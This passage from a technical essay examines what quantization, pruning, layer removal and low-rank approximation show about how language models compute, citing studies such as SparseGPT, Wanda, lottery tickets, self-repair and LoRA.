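They tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. For each copy they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats, and they estimated λ separately by sampling weights nearby. The two quantities rose together along nearly straight lines, and λ accounted for at least 98 percent of the variation after they excluded some copies from the fits.

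This is good evidence of a link, but weaker than the percentage suggests. A rise of 0.5 nats is very large, ten times the rise expected from shrinking a 1-billion-parameter model by a third. Both quantities also increase during training, so they would correlate with many other things that change steadily. Finally, the formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, the logarithm of the number of levels, but the reported lines are for the number of levels.

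The geometric account could also explain the effect of the learning rate, if a lower rate lets training settle into a narrower part of the valley. Kumar and colleagues similarly speculate that the loss becomes more sharply curved as training continues. But a flat direction does not mean that a weight is idle, because in the two-path network a and b can both carry part of the signal while the loss remains flat along the valley.

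### Rounding can undo unlearning

If rounding removed only digits that a network did not use, it should not bring back behaviour that training had removed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that it can. They studied unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular material. In one test, the material was the text of the Harry Potter novels. The unlearning method made that text less likely while keeping the model's other predictions close to the original ones. The researchers then gave the model passages from the novels and scored how closely its continuations matched the real text:

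| Model | Unrounded | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits restored most of what unlearning was supposed to remove. It did not have this effect on a model never trained on the novels, so the text must still have been in the weights after unlearning. Across the unlearning methods designed to preserve general usefulness, models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83 percent after.

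Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning typically uses at most a tenth of the ordinary training learning rate, to avoid damaging everything else. A weight that moves by 2 percent of a rounding step has only about a 2 percent chance of rounding to a different value, so most of the rounded weights are the same as if unlearning had never happened. The step is 16 times as wide at 4 bits as at 8 bits, which would explain why 8-bit rounding left the forgetting intact. The explanation may be incomplete, because the few weights that do cross a threshold jump by a whole step, and in a long sum those jumps could preserve part of the change.

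The researchers also tested a remedy based on their explanation. They raised the learning rate but changed only the parts of the model most relevant to the novels. With the same unlearning method, the score was 16.6 before 4-bit rounding and 16.4 after. But the rounded model's score on related material it was supposed to keep fell from 51.3 to 35.5.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that several unlearning methods still lost much of their effect when the model's weights were rounded to 4 bits, although one called RMU did not.

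These results show that the digits rounding discards can matter a great deal. Very small changes to many weights took the score from 99.8 to 13.0, and rounding reversed most of that change. This behaviour depended on the discarded precision, although average performance did not. The result matters to anyone who studies a rounded copy of a recently fine-tuned model, because the copy may behave more like the model before fine-tuning than the one it was made from, even though rounding is a frozen constraint.

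### Below 3 bits

With very few bits, rounding alone usually does too much damage, so researchers train the network further with its weights rounded. This makes the bottleneck a retrained constraint. Liu and colleagues compared the results at 1, 1.58, 2, 3 and 4 bits, where 1.58 bits means three permitted values. They found a marked change between 2 and 3 bits:

| | 3 and 4 bits | 2 bits and below |
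|---|---|---|
| Further training before gains levelled off | about 10 billion tokens | about 30 billion tokens |
| Accuracy reached | close to the original | below the original |
| Change in the weights, relative to their original size | 10–20% | about 40% |

Liu and colleagues say that at 3 and 4 bits the weights make small adjustments to offset the rounding, which they call "compensation". At 2 bits and below, they propose that the network forms new representations, which they call "reconstruction". If they are right, the network keeps its original computation at 3 and 4 bits but replaces it at 2 bits and below, so an explanation of a 2-bit model might not apply to the original model at all.

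The change in the weights is the most direct evidence for such a boundary, but it does not show that the computation changed. That remains a hypothesis, based on how far the weights moved rather than on a comparison of activations before and after. Rounding steps are several times wider at 2 bits than at 4, so a 40 percent change at 2 bits may move no more weights across a rounding threshold than a 15 percent change does at 4 bits. The study also used different rounding functions on the two sides of the boundary, because no single function worked best at every precision.

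Another of their results suggests that any replacement is only partial. At every precision, including 1 bit, models that started from ordinary trained weights did better than models trained from scratch with rounding, and needed fewer tokens, so something in the original weights remained useful. At 2 bits, the only sign of rerouting described earlier that is still missing is evidence that different parts of the network perform the task after retraining.

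### Precision and sparsity

We can't tell from any of this whether a network's computation is sparse. In the six-weight example, every weight contributed to the answer, and rounding still did little harm.

The storage estimates don't reveal sparsity either. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained sparse models with 32 experts per layer, which used only 8.8 percent of their parameters on each token. These models stored only 1.3 times less information per parameter than ordinary ones.

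Rounding deletes some weights, because any weight smaller than half a step becomes zero. If the weights follow a bell curve centered on zero and the largest is four times the standard deviation, the simplest rounding scheme sets about 22 percent of them to zero at 4 bits and about half at 3 bits. These are always the smallest weights, and they are the same ones whatever the input. A network might survive this because those weights did nothing, or because the errors from removing them mostly cancelled out, and the loss after rounding would look the same either way.

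## What does it show that most weights can be deleted?

Coarse rounding sets many small weights to zero as a side effect. Pruning zeroes weights deliberately, sometimes more than 90 percent of them, and keeps the rest at full precision. The conclusions researchers can draw from a small rise in loss depend partly on how they chose which weights to remove.

### Choosing which weights to delete

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. It ignores how sensitive the loss is to each weight. In 1989, LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced a method called Optimal Brain Damage, which estimates that sensitivity. As *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) explains, it starts from an approximation of how the loss responds to a small change Δw in the weights:

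ΔL ≈ g·Δw + ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss along each weight, and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Two assumptions simplify the formula. If training has converged, the slope is zero and the first term vanishes. If the weights don't interact, only the diagonal entries of H matter. Deleting weight k changes it by −wₖ, so the estimated rise in loss, called the weight's saliency, is

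sₖ = ½ Hₖₖ wₖ²

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 has a saliency of 0.25, twice that of a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1. Magnitude pruning would wrongly delete the first weight because it is smaller. Pruning by magnitude and pruning by saliency agree only when the curvature is about the same for every weight.

Weights do interact, however. A later method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Deleting a weight of 1 from one input causes a mean squared error of 1 in the neuron's output. Increasing the other weight by 0.9 reduces the error to 0.19. Optimal Brain Surgeon scores a weight by the error that remains after the best adjustment. A low score can therefore mean that other weights compensate for the deletion,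 even if the deleted weight had a large effect on the output.

Both methods also assume that the change is small. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that they need the curvature to stay constant throughout the change, which is doubtful when half the weights are removed at once. Researchers can reduce the problem by pruning gradually or by recalculating the Hessian as they prune.

### Deleting half of a language model

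The best pruning methods used to require long retraining, which takes a lot of compute for models with billions of weights. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) avoided this by applying Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time. The method runs 128 passages of web text through the model, deletes the weights whose removal would change each layer's output least, and adjusts other weights in the layer to compensate. With half its weights deleted, the 175-billion-parameter OPT model's perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21, whereas magnitude pruning raised it to about 43,000. The new method harmed smaller models more, raising the loss by 0.08 nats at 2.7 billion parameters and by 0.29 nats at 125 million.

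SparseGPT changes the surviving weights, so it is not strictly a frozen constraint, although it doesn't train the whole model further. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) deleted weights and left the rest unchanged. Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the overall size of its input on sample text, then deletes the lowest-scoring half of the weights going into each neuron. This amounts to Optimal Brain Damage using the error in one neuron's output instead of the network's loss. Including the inputs matters because the few activations that complicate rounding, which are about 100 times the size of the rest, also make even tiny weights important.

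The table shows what happened to the original LLaMA models. The last column gives the perplexity of an intact model from the same family with about half as many parameters.

| Model | Intact perplexity | Half the weights deleted, rest frozen | Rise in loss (nats) | Intact model of about half the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 5.09 | 6.15 | 0.19 | 5.68 |
| 30 billion | 4.77 | 5.24 | 0.09 | 5.09 |
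| 65 billion | 3.56 | 4.57 | 0.25 | 4.77 |

By this measure, deleting half of a model's weights hurts performance about as much as training a model half the size. The pruned 65-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the intact 30-billion one, but the other two pruned models did slightly worse than smaller intact models from the same family. The loss looks much smaller when measured by accuracy. The largest model's average score on seven tasks fell only from 67.0 to 66.7 percent.

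The results also depend on small details of the selection rule. Magnitude pruning of the 7-billion-parameter model gave a perplexity of 17.3 when it compared weights across a whole layer, but 8.9 when it compared only weights applied to the same input. So the collapse of a magnitude-pruned model doesn't show that the model needed all its weights. But deleting 70 percent of the weights with Wanda raised perplexity from 5.7 to 84.5, and adjusting the surviving weights brought it down only to 29.7.

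### What retraining adds

Sun and colleagues also trained the pruned 7-billion-parameter model further, keeping the deleted weights at zero. They tried training a small add-on and training all the surviving weights. They repeated the tests with a stricter pattern, known as 2:4, in which two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero so that chips can run the model faster. These are the rises in loss, in nats, compared with the intact model:

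| Pattern | Frozen | Small add-on trained | All surviving weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any half of the inputs to each neuron | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two of every four weights | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

In the first row, retraining recovered about four fifths of the performance lost to pruning. Reporting only the final column would make the deleted weights look far less important to the original model than the frozen test suggests. The comparison also slightly favors pruning, because the intact model received no extra training.

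Longer training can preserve more of a pruned model's performance. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) says that two methods have produced lossless 2:4 versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. *SpenseGPT* (2026) says that 2:4 pruning needs significant training to succeed, and that accuracy otherwise drops noticeably. Models can therefore perform well with this pattern, but their original weights do not already fit it.

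Deleting 90 percent or more of a language model's weights still hurts its performance, even after retraining. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, pruned with Wanda and then fully retrained, had a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 31 with 10 percent of its weights and 196 with 1 percent. The intact model scores about 5. The paper's method did better by choosing the surviving connections gradually while the model adapted. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also reports that its method beat one-shot pruning followed by retraining on most tasks, with the same amount of training.

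The advantage of choosing weights during training suggests that the best sparse network partly forms during that process. If a good, very sparse network had already existed inside the trained one, choosing it at the start and then retraining might have worked just as well. This advantage isn't proof, because the scores used for one-shot selection are least reliable when nearly all the weights are about to be deleted.

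### Removing whole layers

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can remove a layer and connect its neighbours directly. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of layers whose input and output differed least in direction, then sometimes "healed" the model with a small amount of further training.

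With the remaining weights frozen, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as layers were removed, then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. Healing delayed the drop only slightly. Healed Llama 2 models reached it after 45 to 55 percent of their layers were removed, and healed Qwen models after only about 20 percent. In frozen models, next-token prediction loss rose sharply at about the same point as accuracy collapsed, but in healed models it rose slowly and steadily. A healed model could therefore still predict ordinary text fairly well after losing its ability to answer the exam questions.

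Gromov and colleagues also tried simply removing the deepest layers except the last. In the frozen 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this did much more damage than removing the layers they had carefully chosen. After healing, the two versions performed about equally well. They see this as evidence that healing repairs the join between layers rather than teaching the model new knowledge. This result also means we can't use the healed score to determine which layers the original model could best do without.

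The removable layers did contribute to performance, because scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, began to fall as soon as any layers were removed. But later work suggests that the deeper layers do less than they could. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the second half of the layers does not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers, and that harder inputs do not lead to deeper processing. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds similar underuse across model sizes and training strategies.

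One proposed explanation for why later layers contribute little is the way transformers normalize their activations. According to *Void in Language Models* (2025), the variance of the residual stream can grow exponentially with depth, which leaves the later layers passing their input through almost unchanged. If so, these layers are spare capacity created by the training method, and their small contribution would be little evidence about whether the remaining computation is sparse.

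### The case for intrinsic sparsity

The gap between magnitude pruning and the newer methods fits intrinsic sparsity, which predicts that whether a frozen network still works depends on keeping the right parts. Sun and colleagues conclude that language models contain effective sparse subnetworks that are "exact", because the remaining weights work without adjustment. However, magnitude pruning is a biased comparison because it systematically deletes small weights on very large inputs, so it could easily do more harm than random deletion.

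Another common argument comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can learn the task on its own. More precisely, let θ₀ be the starting weights and let m be a mask, a list of zeros and ones that says which weights to keep. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss after j training steps, with test accuracy a. The hypothesis says that some mask keeps only a small fraction of the weights and that the masked network, trained from the same starting values, reaches its own lowest validation loss after j′ steps with accuracy a′, where

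j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a

To find such a "winning ticket", Frankle and Carbin trained the full network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained again, usually over several rounds. In a digit classifier with 266,000 weights, a ticket with 21 percent of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38 percent sooner than the full network. Even a ticket with 3.6 percent performed about as well as the original. When they gave the 21 percent network new random starting values, it took 2.5 times as long as the ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate.

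Because the subnetwork in this hypothesis is trained, the result shows that a small network with the right starting values can learn the task, much as training a constrained network from scratch would. It does not show that the large network, once trained, relies on the same small set of weights. That conclusion would require something like Frankle and Carbin's separate conjecture that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights, which they described as untested.

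### A hundred noisy copies

Even a network that uses all its parts can keep working after heavy pruning. Suppose a signal s is either 1 or −1, and 100 neurons each carry a copy of s plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The network averages the copies by giving each a weight of 1/100. A researcher then deletes some of them at random.

| Copies kept | Average output for s = 1, weights frozen | Noise after rescaling (standard deviation) | Chance of the wrong sign |
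|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.10 | negligible |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.14 | negligible |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.08% |

Deleting half the copies halves the output, which could disrupt later layers that depend on its size. Doubling the surviving weights restores the right average, leaving only a rise in noise from 0.10 to 0.14. If later layers use only the sign, the network works without rescaling and is right more than 99.9 percent of the time even with 90 copies deleted. Yet before the deletion, every copy contributed equally to every answer, so the computation was redundant but not sparse.

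In real pruning, retraining or Optimal Brain Surgeon can also find the rescaling. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes how its version of Optimal Brain Surgeon shifts the input lost through deleted connections onto the remaining correlated inputs.

Testing the deleted half in place of the kept half would help to distinguish redundancy from sparsity. In this example, the 50 deleted copies would work as well as the 50 the researcher kept. If a network is intrinsically sparse, the deleted part should fail badly on its own. Showing that a chosen half beats a random half isn't enough, because some copies in a redundant code may be less noisy than others, and choosing those would also help.

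### Masks that create a working network

A search over masks can also produce a computation that wasn't there before. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found masks that make untrained networks perform far better than chance without changing the surviving weights. One masked network reached 86 percent accuracy on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and another reached 41 percent on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs. Both datasets have ten classes, so guessing gives about 10 percent.

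Better searches and larger networks give stronger results. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that a large random image network contained a subnetwork with untrained weights that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matched its performance on ImageNet. In *Slot Machines* (2021), the search chose one of several fixed random values for each connection. With only two values per connection, a digit classifier reached 97.0 percent accuracy.

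The strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which generalizes these findings, is that a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without training. Malach and colleagues proved a version of it for sufficiently overparameterized networks, and Pensia and colleagues later gave a proof by construction. *Pixelated Butterfly* (2021) notes that the later proof relies on the subset-sum problem, which is to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a target.

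Suppose a trained network needs a weight of 0.36, and a random network has six parallel connections with weights of 0.62, −0.81, 0.29, −0.17, 0.45 and −0.38. Deleting all but 0.29, 0.45 and −0.38 leaves a total of exactly 0.36. Six connections have 64 possible subsets, and each additional connection doubles that number, so a subset of a modest number of random weights can come very close to a target weight. Repeating this for every weight in the trained network produces a close copy of it by deletion alone.

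Choosing a mask to maximize performance is therefore a form of training. If this search finds a small working subnetwork in a trained model, it may have built part of the function it appears to have found. This is especially concerning when researchers optimize a mask to extract the circuit for one narrow task. They can check for it by running the same search on an untrained copy of the model and measuring how well the resulting subnetwork performs.

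The objection is much weaker against Wanda, which chooses weights to delete using the sizes of weights and inputs, without testing whether a mask improves the model's predictions. Measuring the inputs on one text sample instead of the usual 128 raised the pruned 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity only from 7.26 to 7.66. Such a simple rule is unlikely to build a language model out of random weights, so most of the pruned model's ability must come from training.

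### Compensation while the model runs

Even when the remaining weights are frozen and the selection rule is simple, a deletion test can underestimate what the deleted parts were doing, because later layers may compensate. For a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual prompts, *The Hydra Effect* compares how much a layer directly adds to the score of the model's preferred next token with how much that score falls when the layer is ablated. When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Ablating a layer that directly added 1 point might therefore lower the score by only 0.3.

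Some of the recovery came from later attention layers that increased their contribution. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score and lowered it less when it was already reduced. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so it had not learned this resilience that way.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found a similar effect for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, on a broad sample of training text. The effect was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. They attributed perhaps 30 percent of it to the model dividing the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before making its prediction. Removing a head's output tends to make the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains.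 This is similar to the rescaling in the example of the noisy copies, but it happens automatically, without any change to the weights.

Neighbouring layers may also cancel part of each other's work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, a layer's output tends to point partly against the output of the layer before it. The opposition grew stronger when they amplified the earlier output. When they removed that output, the next layer partly supplied it, especially early in the network. They caution that complete removal puts the model in an unusual state and that a separate repair mechanism may be responsible for this replacement. If the cancellation does depend on the earlier layer, removing that layer also removes the need for cancellation, so the total effect could be small even though both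 layers were active.

A backup that works only when the main part fails is particularly hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that removing one part at a time from an intact model can fail to distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant part, because removing either one changes nothing. Its method first removes the main parts, then looks for other parts whose removal now does more damage. This recovered the known backup heads on a well-studied task, and the method also worked on eight models from six other families.

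Models don't always compensate for a deletion. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data and found that one of them often recovered its performance after a later layer was disturbed, but not after an early one was. Compensation therefore needs to be measured in each case, and the possibility of it doesn't justify dismissing every frozen test.

### What the evidence supports

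Frozen pruning still shows that about half the weights of a large language model can produce similar predictions on ordinary text, without retraining or a search for good performance. The loss rises noticeably, but the pruned model is still capable. The model therefore needs at most about half of its original weights to perform at that level. Redundancy and compensation don't undermine this conclusion, because both concern what the deleted weights did before they were removed.

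The evidence also shows that useful selection rules must take the inputs into account, and that weights are not interchangeable under every rule. It does not show that the deleted weights were idle. To support that claim, researchers would need to measure those weights' direct contributions in the intact model, test them on their own, and remove them together with possible backups. Results after retraining can't replace those tests.

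Standard pruning also deletes the same weights for every input, whereas intrinsic sparsity is the claim that the network uses only a few parts on any one input. A model might use a different 1 percent of its weights for each topic. It would then be extremely sparse on any given input, but permanently deleting 90 percent of its weights would ruin it. Pruning results are therefore not good evidence for or against intrinsic sparsity, whether language models still work at 50 percent pruning or fail at high levels.

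Deleting individual weights tests for sparsity only in the basis in which the model stores them. A computation that looks dense in that basis could be sparse in terms of "virtual weights", the effective connections between distant parts of the model through the residual stream.

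## What does it show that low-rank approximations work?

A low-rank approximation removes whole directions from a matrix rather than single entries, so it can exploit simplicity that pruning misses. But "low rank" can describe a network's weights, its activations or the changes made by fine-tuning, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Rank and singular values

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into pieces of rank 1:

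W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of a matrix's singular value decomposition takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by a singular value σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, and the first k add up to the rank-k matrix closest to the original.

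For example, the matrix with rows (6, 4) and (4, 6) has singular values of 10 and 2. Its first piece has rows (5, 5) and (5, 5), and its second has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first piece accounts for 100/104, or 96 percent, of the sum of the squared entries. For the input (1, 1), the first piece alone gives the exact output, (10, 10). For the input (1, −1), it gives (0, 0) instead of (2, −2). The approximation is therefore exact if the two inputs are always equal, but it can't be used for a task that depends on their difference.

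Storing an m-by-n matrix of rank r as the product of two thin matrices takes r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a square matrix, this saves space only if r is less than half the width. As *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022) points out, keeping the largest 30 percent of the singular values removes only about 40 percent of the parameters.

Low rank is also different from sparsity. The first piece above has rank 1 but no zeros, while a matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere is very sparse but has full rank.

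Four claims are easy to confuse:

- A trained network's weight matrices are nearly low rank.
- Its activations lie in a few dimensions.
- Fine-tuning can succeed with low-rank changes to the weights.
- A network trained from scratch with a low-rank part performs well.

### Are the weights low rank?

Most weight matrices in language models are not close to low rank. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that the weights have high rank although the activations do not, so applying the SVD directly to the weights causes large errors. Methods that take the inputs into account do better, as in pruning, but the damage still grows quickly as compression increases. With the method in *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026), the perplexity of LLaMA 7B rose from 8.24 at the mildest of four settings to 18.29 at the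 strongest, a difference of 0.80 nats. Rounding a model to 4 bits after cutting it to 60 percent of its parameters added only 0.06 nats, so a model's tolerance for rounding does not imply that its weights can be reduced to low rank.

Small singular values can also be essential. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) describes networks that stayed at chance accuracy when the learned changes to their main weight matrices were cut to the 50 largest singular values. Those 50 accounted for about 88 percent of the changes' squared Frobenius norm. Accuracy began to recover only when 80 to 100 were kept.

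### When lower rank improves accuracy

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found in *The Truth is in There* that reducing the rank of a single matrix can make a model more accurate. Their method, LASER, reduces the rank after training, without retraining the model. They searched for the matrix, layer and rank that gave the best accuracy on 20 percent of a dataset, then tested that choice on the rest. Reducing the rank of early MLP layers did harm, but reducing it in late ones often helped, even with well over 90 percent of the matrix's components removed. On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J rose from 13.1 to 24.0 percent. Llama 2 improved by only 2 percentage points on the same questions, and GPT-J did not improve on HotPotQA, which requires longer answers.

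The largest gains were on facts that were rare in the training data. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small pieces instead, GPT-J tended to produce common words such as "the", or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that the matrix held conflicting answers and that removing the small pieces let the model give the correct one. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives a similar account, in which reducing the rank of MLP layers shifts a model from generic words to answers inferred from the context.

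If this is right, the model was using the discarded pieces, because removing an unused piece could not have changed an answer. They also seem to have helped it predict ordinary text. Reducing the rank of an MLP's input matrix raised GPT-J's score on factual questions, but it also raised the model's perplexity on its own training data from 4.8 to 5.0. That is an increase in loss of about 0.04 nats, very roughly what the earlier scaling law predicts from losing between a quarter and a half of the model's parameters.

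LASER can recover rare facts, even though Wang and Bagci found that compressed models tend to lose facts with rarer answers first. These findings are compatible because LASER makes one change, chosen for helping with the task, and does not compress the whole model. Its success is only weak evidence that the whole computation has low rank, because the other matrices keep their full rank and models can often still work without entire late layers.

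### Are the activations low-dimensional?

The answer depends on the part of the network and on the measure. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) estimates that attention outputs in the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model vary substantially along about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

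*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports a low stable rank for several kinds of attention activations in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so one dominant direction is enough to make it low. The two-by-two matrix above has a stable rank of 104/100, or 1.04, even though a task may need both dimensions.

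Directions that ordinary inputs rarely use may still affect the output. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that in most attention heads of a model's final layer, less than half of the dimensions captured 90 percent of the variance in the value vectors, which carry the information a head collects from each token. The researchers then trained extra vectors, placed before the prompt, to improve the model's reasoning. About 80 percent of these vectors' squared length lay outside the dimensions that the original model mostly used.

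### Latent attention

Attention is also where a low-rank bottleneck has worked well from the start of training. An attention layer gives each token a key, which determines how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a value. A model normally stores the keys and values of all its heads for every token it has read. DeepSeek-V3, a large open language model, instead stores a short "latent" vector c, which it computes from the layer's input h and expands when needed:

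c = W_down h, keys = W_K c, values = W_V c

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that this design, called multi-head latent attention, amounts to replacing a large matrix with the product of two thinner ones. In a layer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions each, the keys and values would contain 8,192 numbers per token. A latent vector of 512 numbers would be a sixteenth that size, although the model must also store a short extra key that encodes position. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes performance as comparable to that of standard attention.

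Latent attention shows that a strong language model doesn't need full-rank keys and values. Because models that use it are trained with this constraint from the start, their performance doesn't show that ordinary models already worked this way. The computation as a whole isn't narrow either, because every layer computes a new latent vector from the full-width residual stream. A 512-dimensional latent vector can also hold more than 512 features through superposition. The location of the bottleneck probably matters too. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to train networks with low-rank weight matrices, which did not match the performance of ordinary networks.

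### Why small updates can be enough

The evidence for low rank is strongest for fine-tuning. It began with a measure called intrinsic dimension, introduced in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). Instead of training all D weights of a network, the researchers trained a short list of d numbers, z, and computed the weights from it:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the starting point and P is a fixed random matrix. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which training finds a good solution.

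*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of solutions. Suppose the earlier two-path network solves its task whenever a + b = 4. The solutions form a line in a plane, so the intrinsic dimension is 2 − 1 = 1. Almost any random line through the plane crosses the line of solutions, so training one number is enough. With 1,000 paths, the intrinsic dimension would still be 1, even if the network used all of them. A low intrinsic dimension therefore means that there are many solutions, each of which may still use many parts of the network.

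Aghajanyan and colleagues later applied the measure to pretrained language models. As Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) recount in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, they found that training a small number of parameters could achieve 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning. This motivated low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A:

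W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The update has rank at most r, and α controls its strength. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes when LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but only when it was applied to the MLP layers and not just to attention. It fell behind when the data held more information than the added parameters could store. With reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

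Thinking Machines explains why low-rank updates work here by counting bits. With the training method used, a right-or-wrong reward provides at most about one bit per answer. One experiment had about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 update to the 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold that information. The full model could store 16 billion bits, at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. A small update was enough because the reward taught the model so little, so we can't infer from it the rank of the computation that produced the answers.

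Updates can also be simple when training doesn't limit their rank. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took models trained by reinforcement learning without such a limit and kept only the largest rank-1 piece of each matrix's update, rescaled to the strength of the whole update. The resulting models reached about 99 percent of the fully trained models' accuracy on average. That share includes problems the original models could already solve. If training raised accuracy from 60 to 80 percent, for example, a model at 79.2 percent would have 99 percent of the final accuracy but 96 percent of the gain. Updates from supervised fine-tuning could not be reduced this far.

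*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights effectively unchanged in the models studied, but that the updates had more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. This is compatible with Cai and colleagues' result because rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small, while Cai and colleagues tested the effect of the largest one alone. Mukherjee and colleagues also note that a sparse update does not make the resulting model sparse.

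### Thirteen parameters

The most extreme case is in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the strongest singular directions and values of the frozen matrix W, usually just two of each, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Only the v's are trained, and many matrices can share them. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems:

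| Parameters trained | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 78.0 | 54.6 |
| 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters achieved two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 achieved 87 percent. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, far too little to store a method for solving mathematics problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

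Suppose a network contains a French translator and a German translator, each with full-rank matrices, and a single weight determines which one supplies the output. Changing that weight changes every answer but doesn't make either translator simpler. The update is one-dimensional because it selects between two abilities, so we can't infer the rank or sparsity of either translator from the update's size.

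Several findings fit this explanation. TinyLoRA can only recombine directions that are already strong in each matrix. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. Thinking Machines points out that a model learns nothing from this kind of reinforcement learning if it never earns a reward, so it must already produce some correct answers. Supervised training, which requires the model to learn the details of example solutions, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance.

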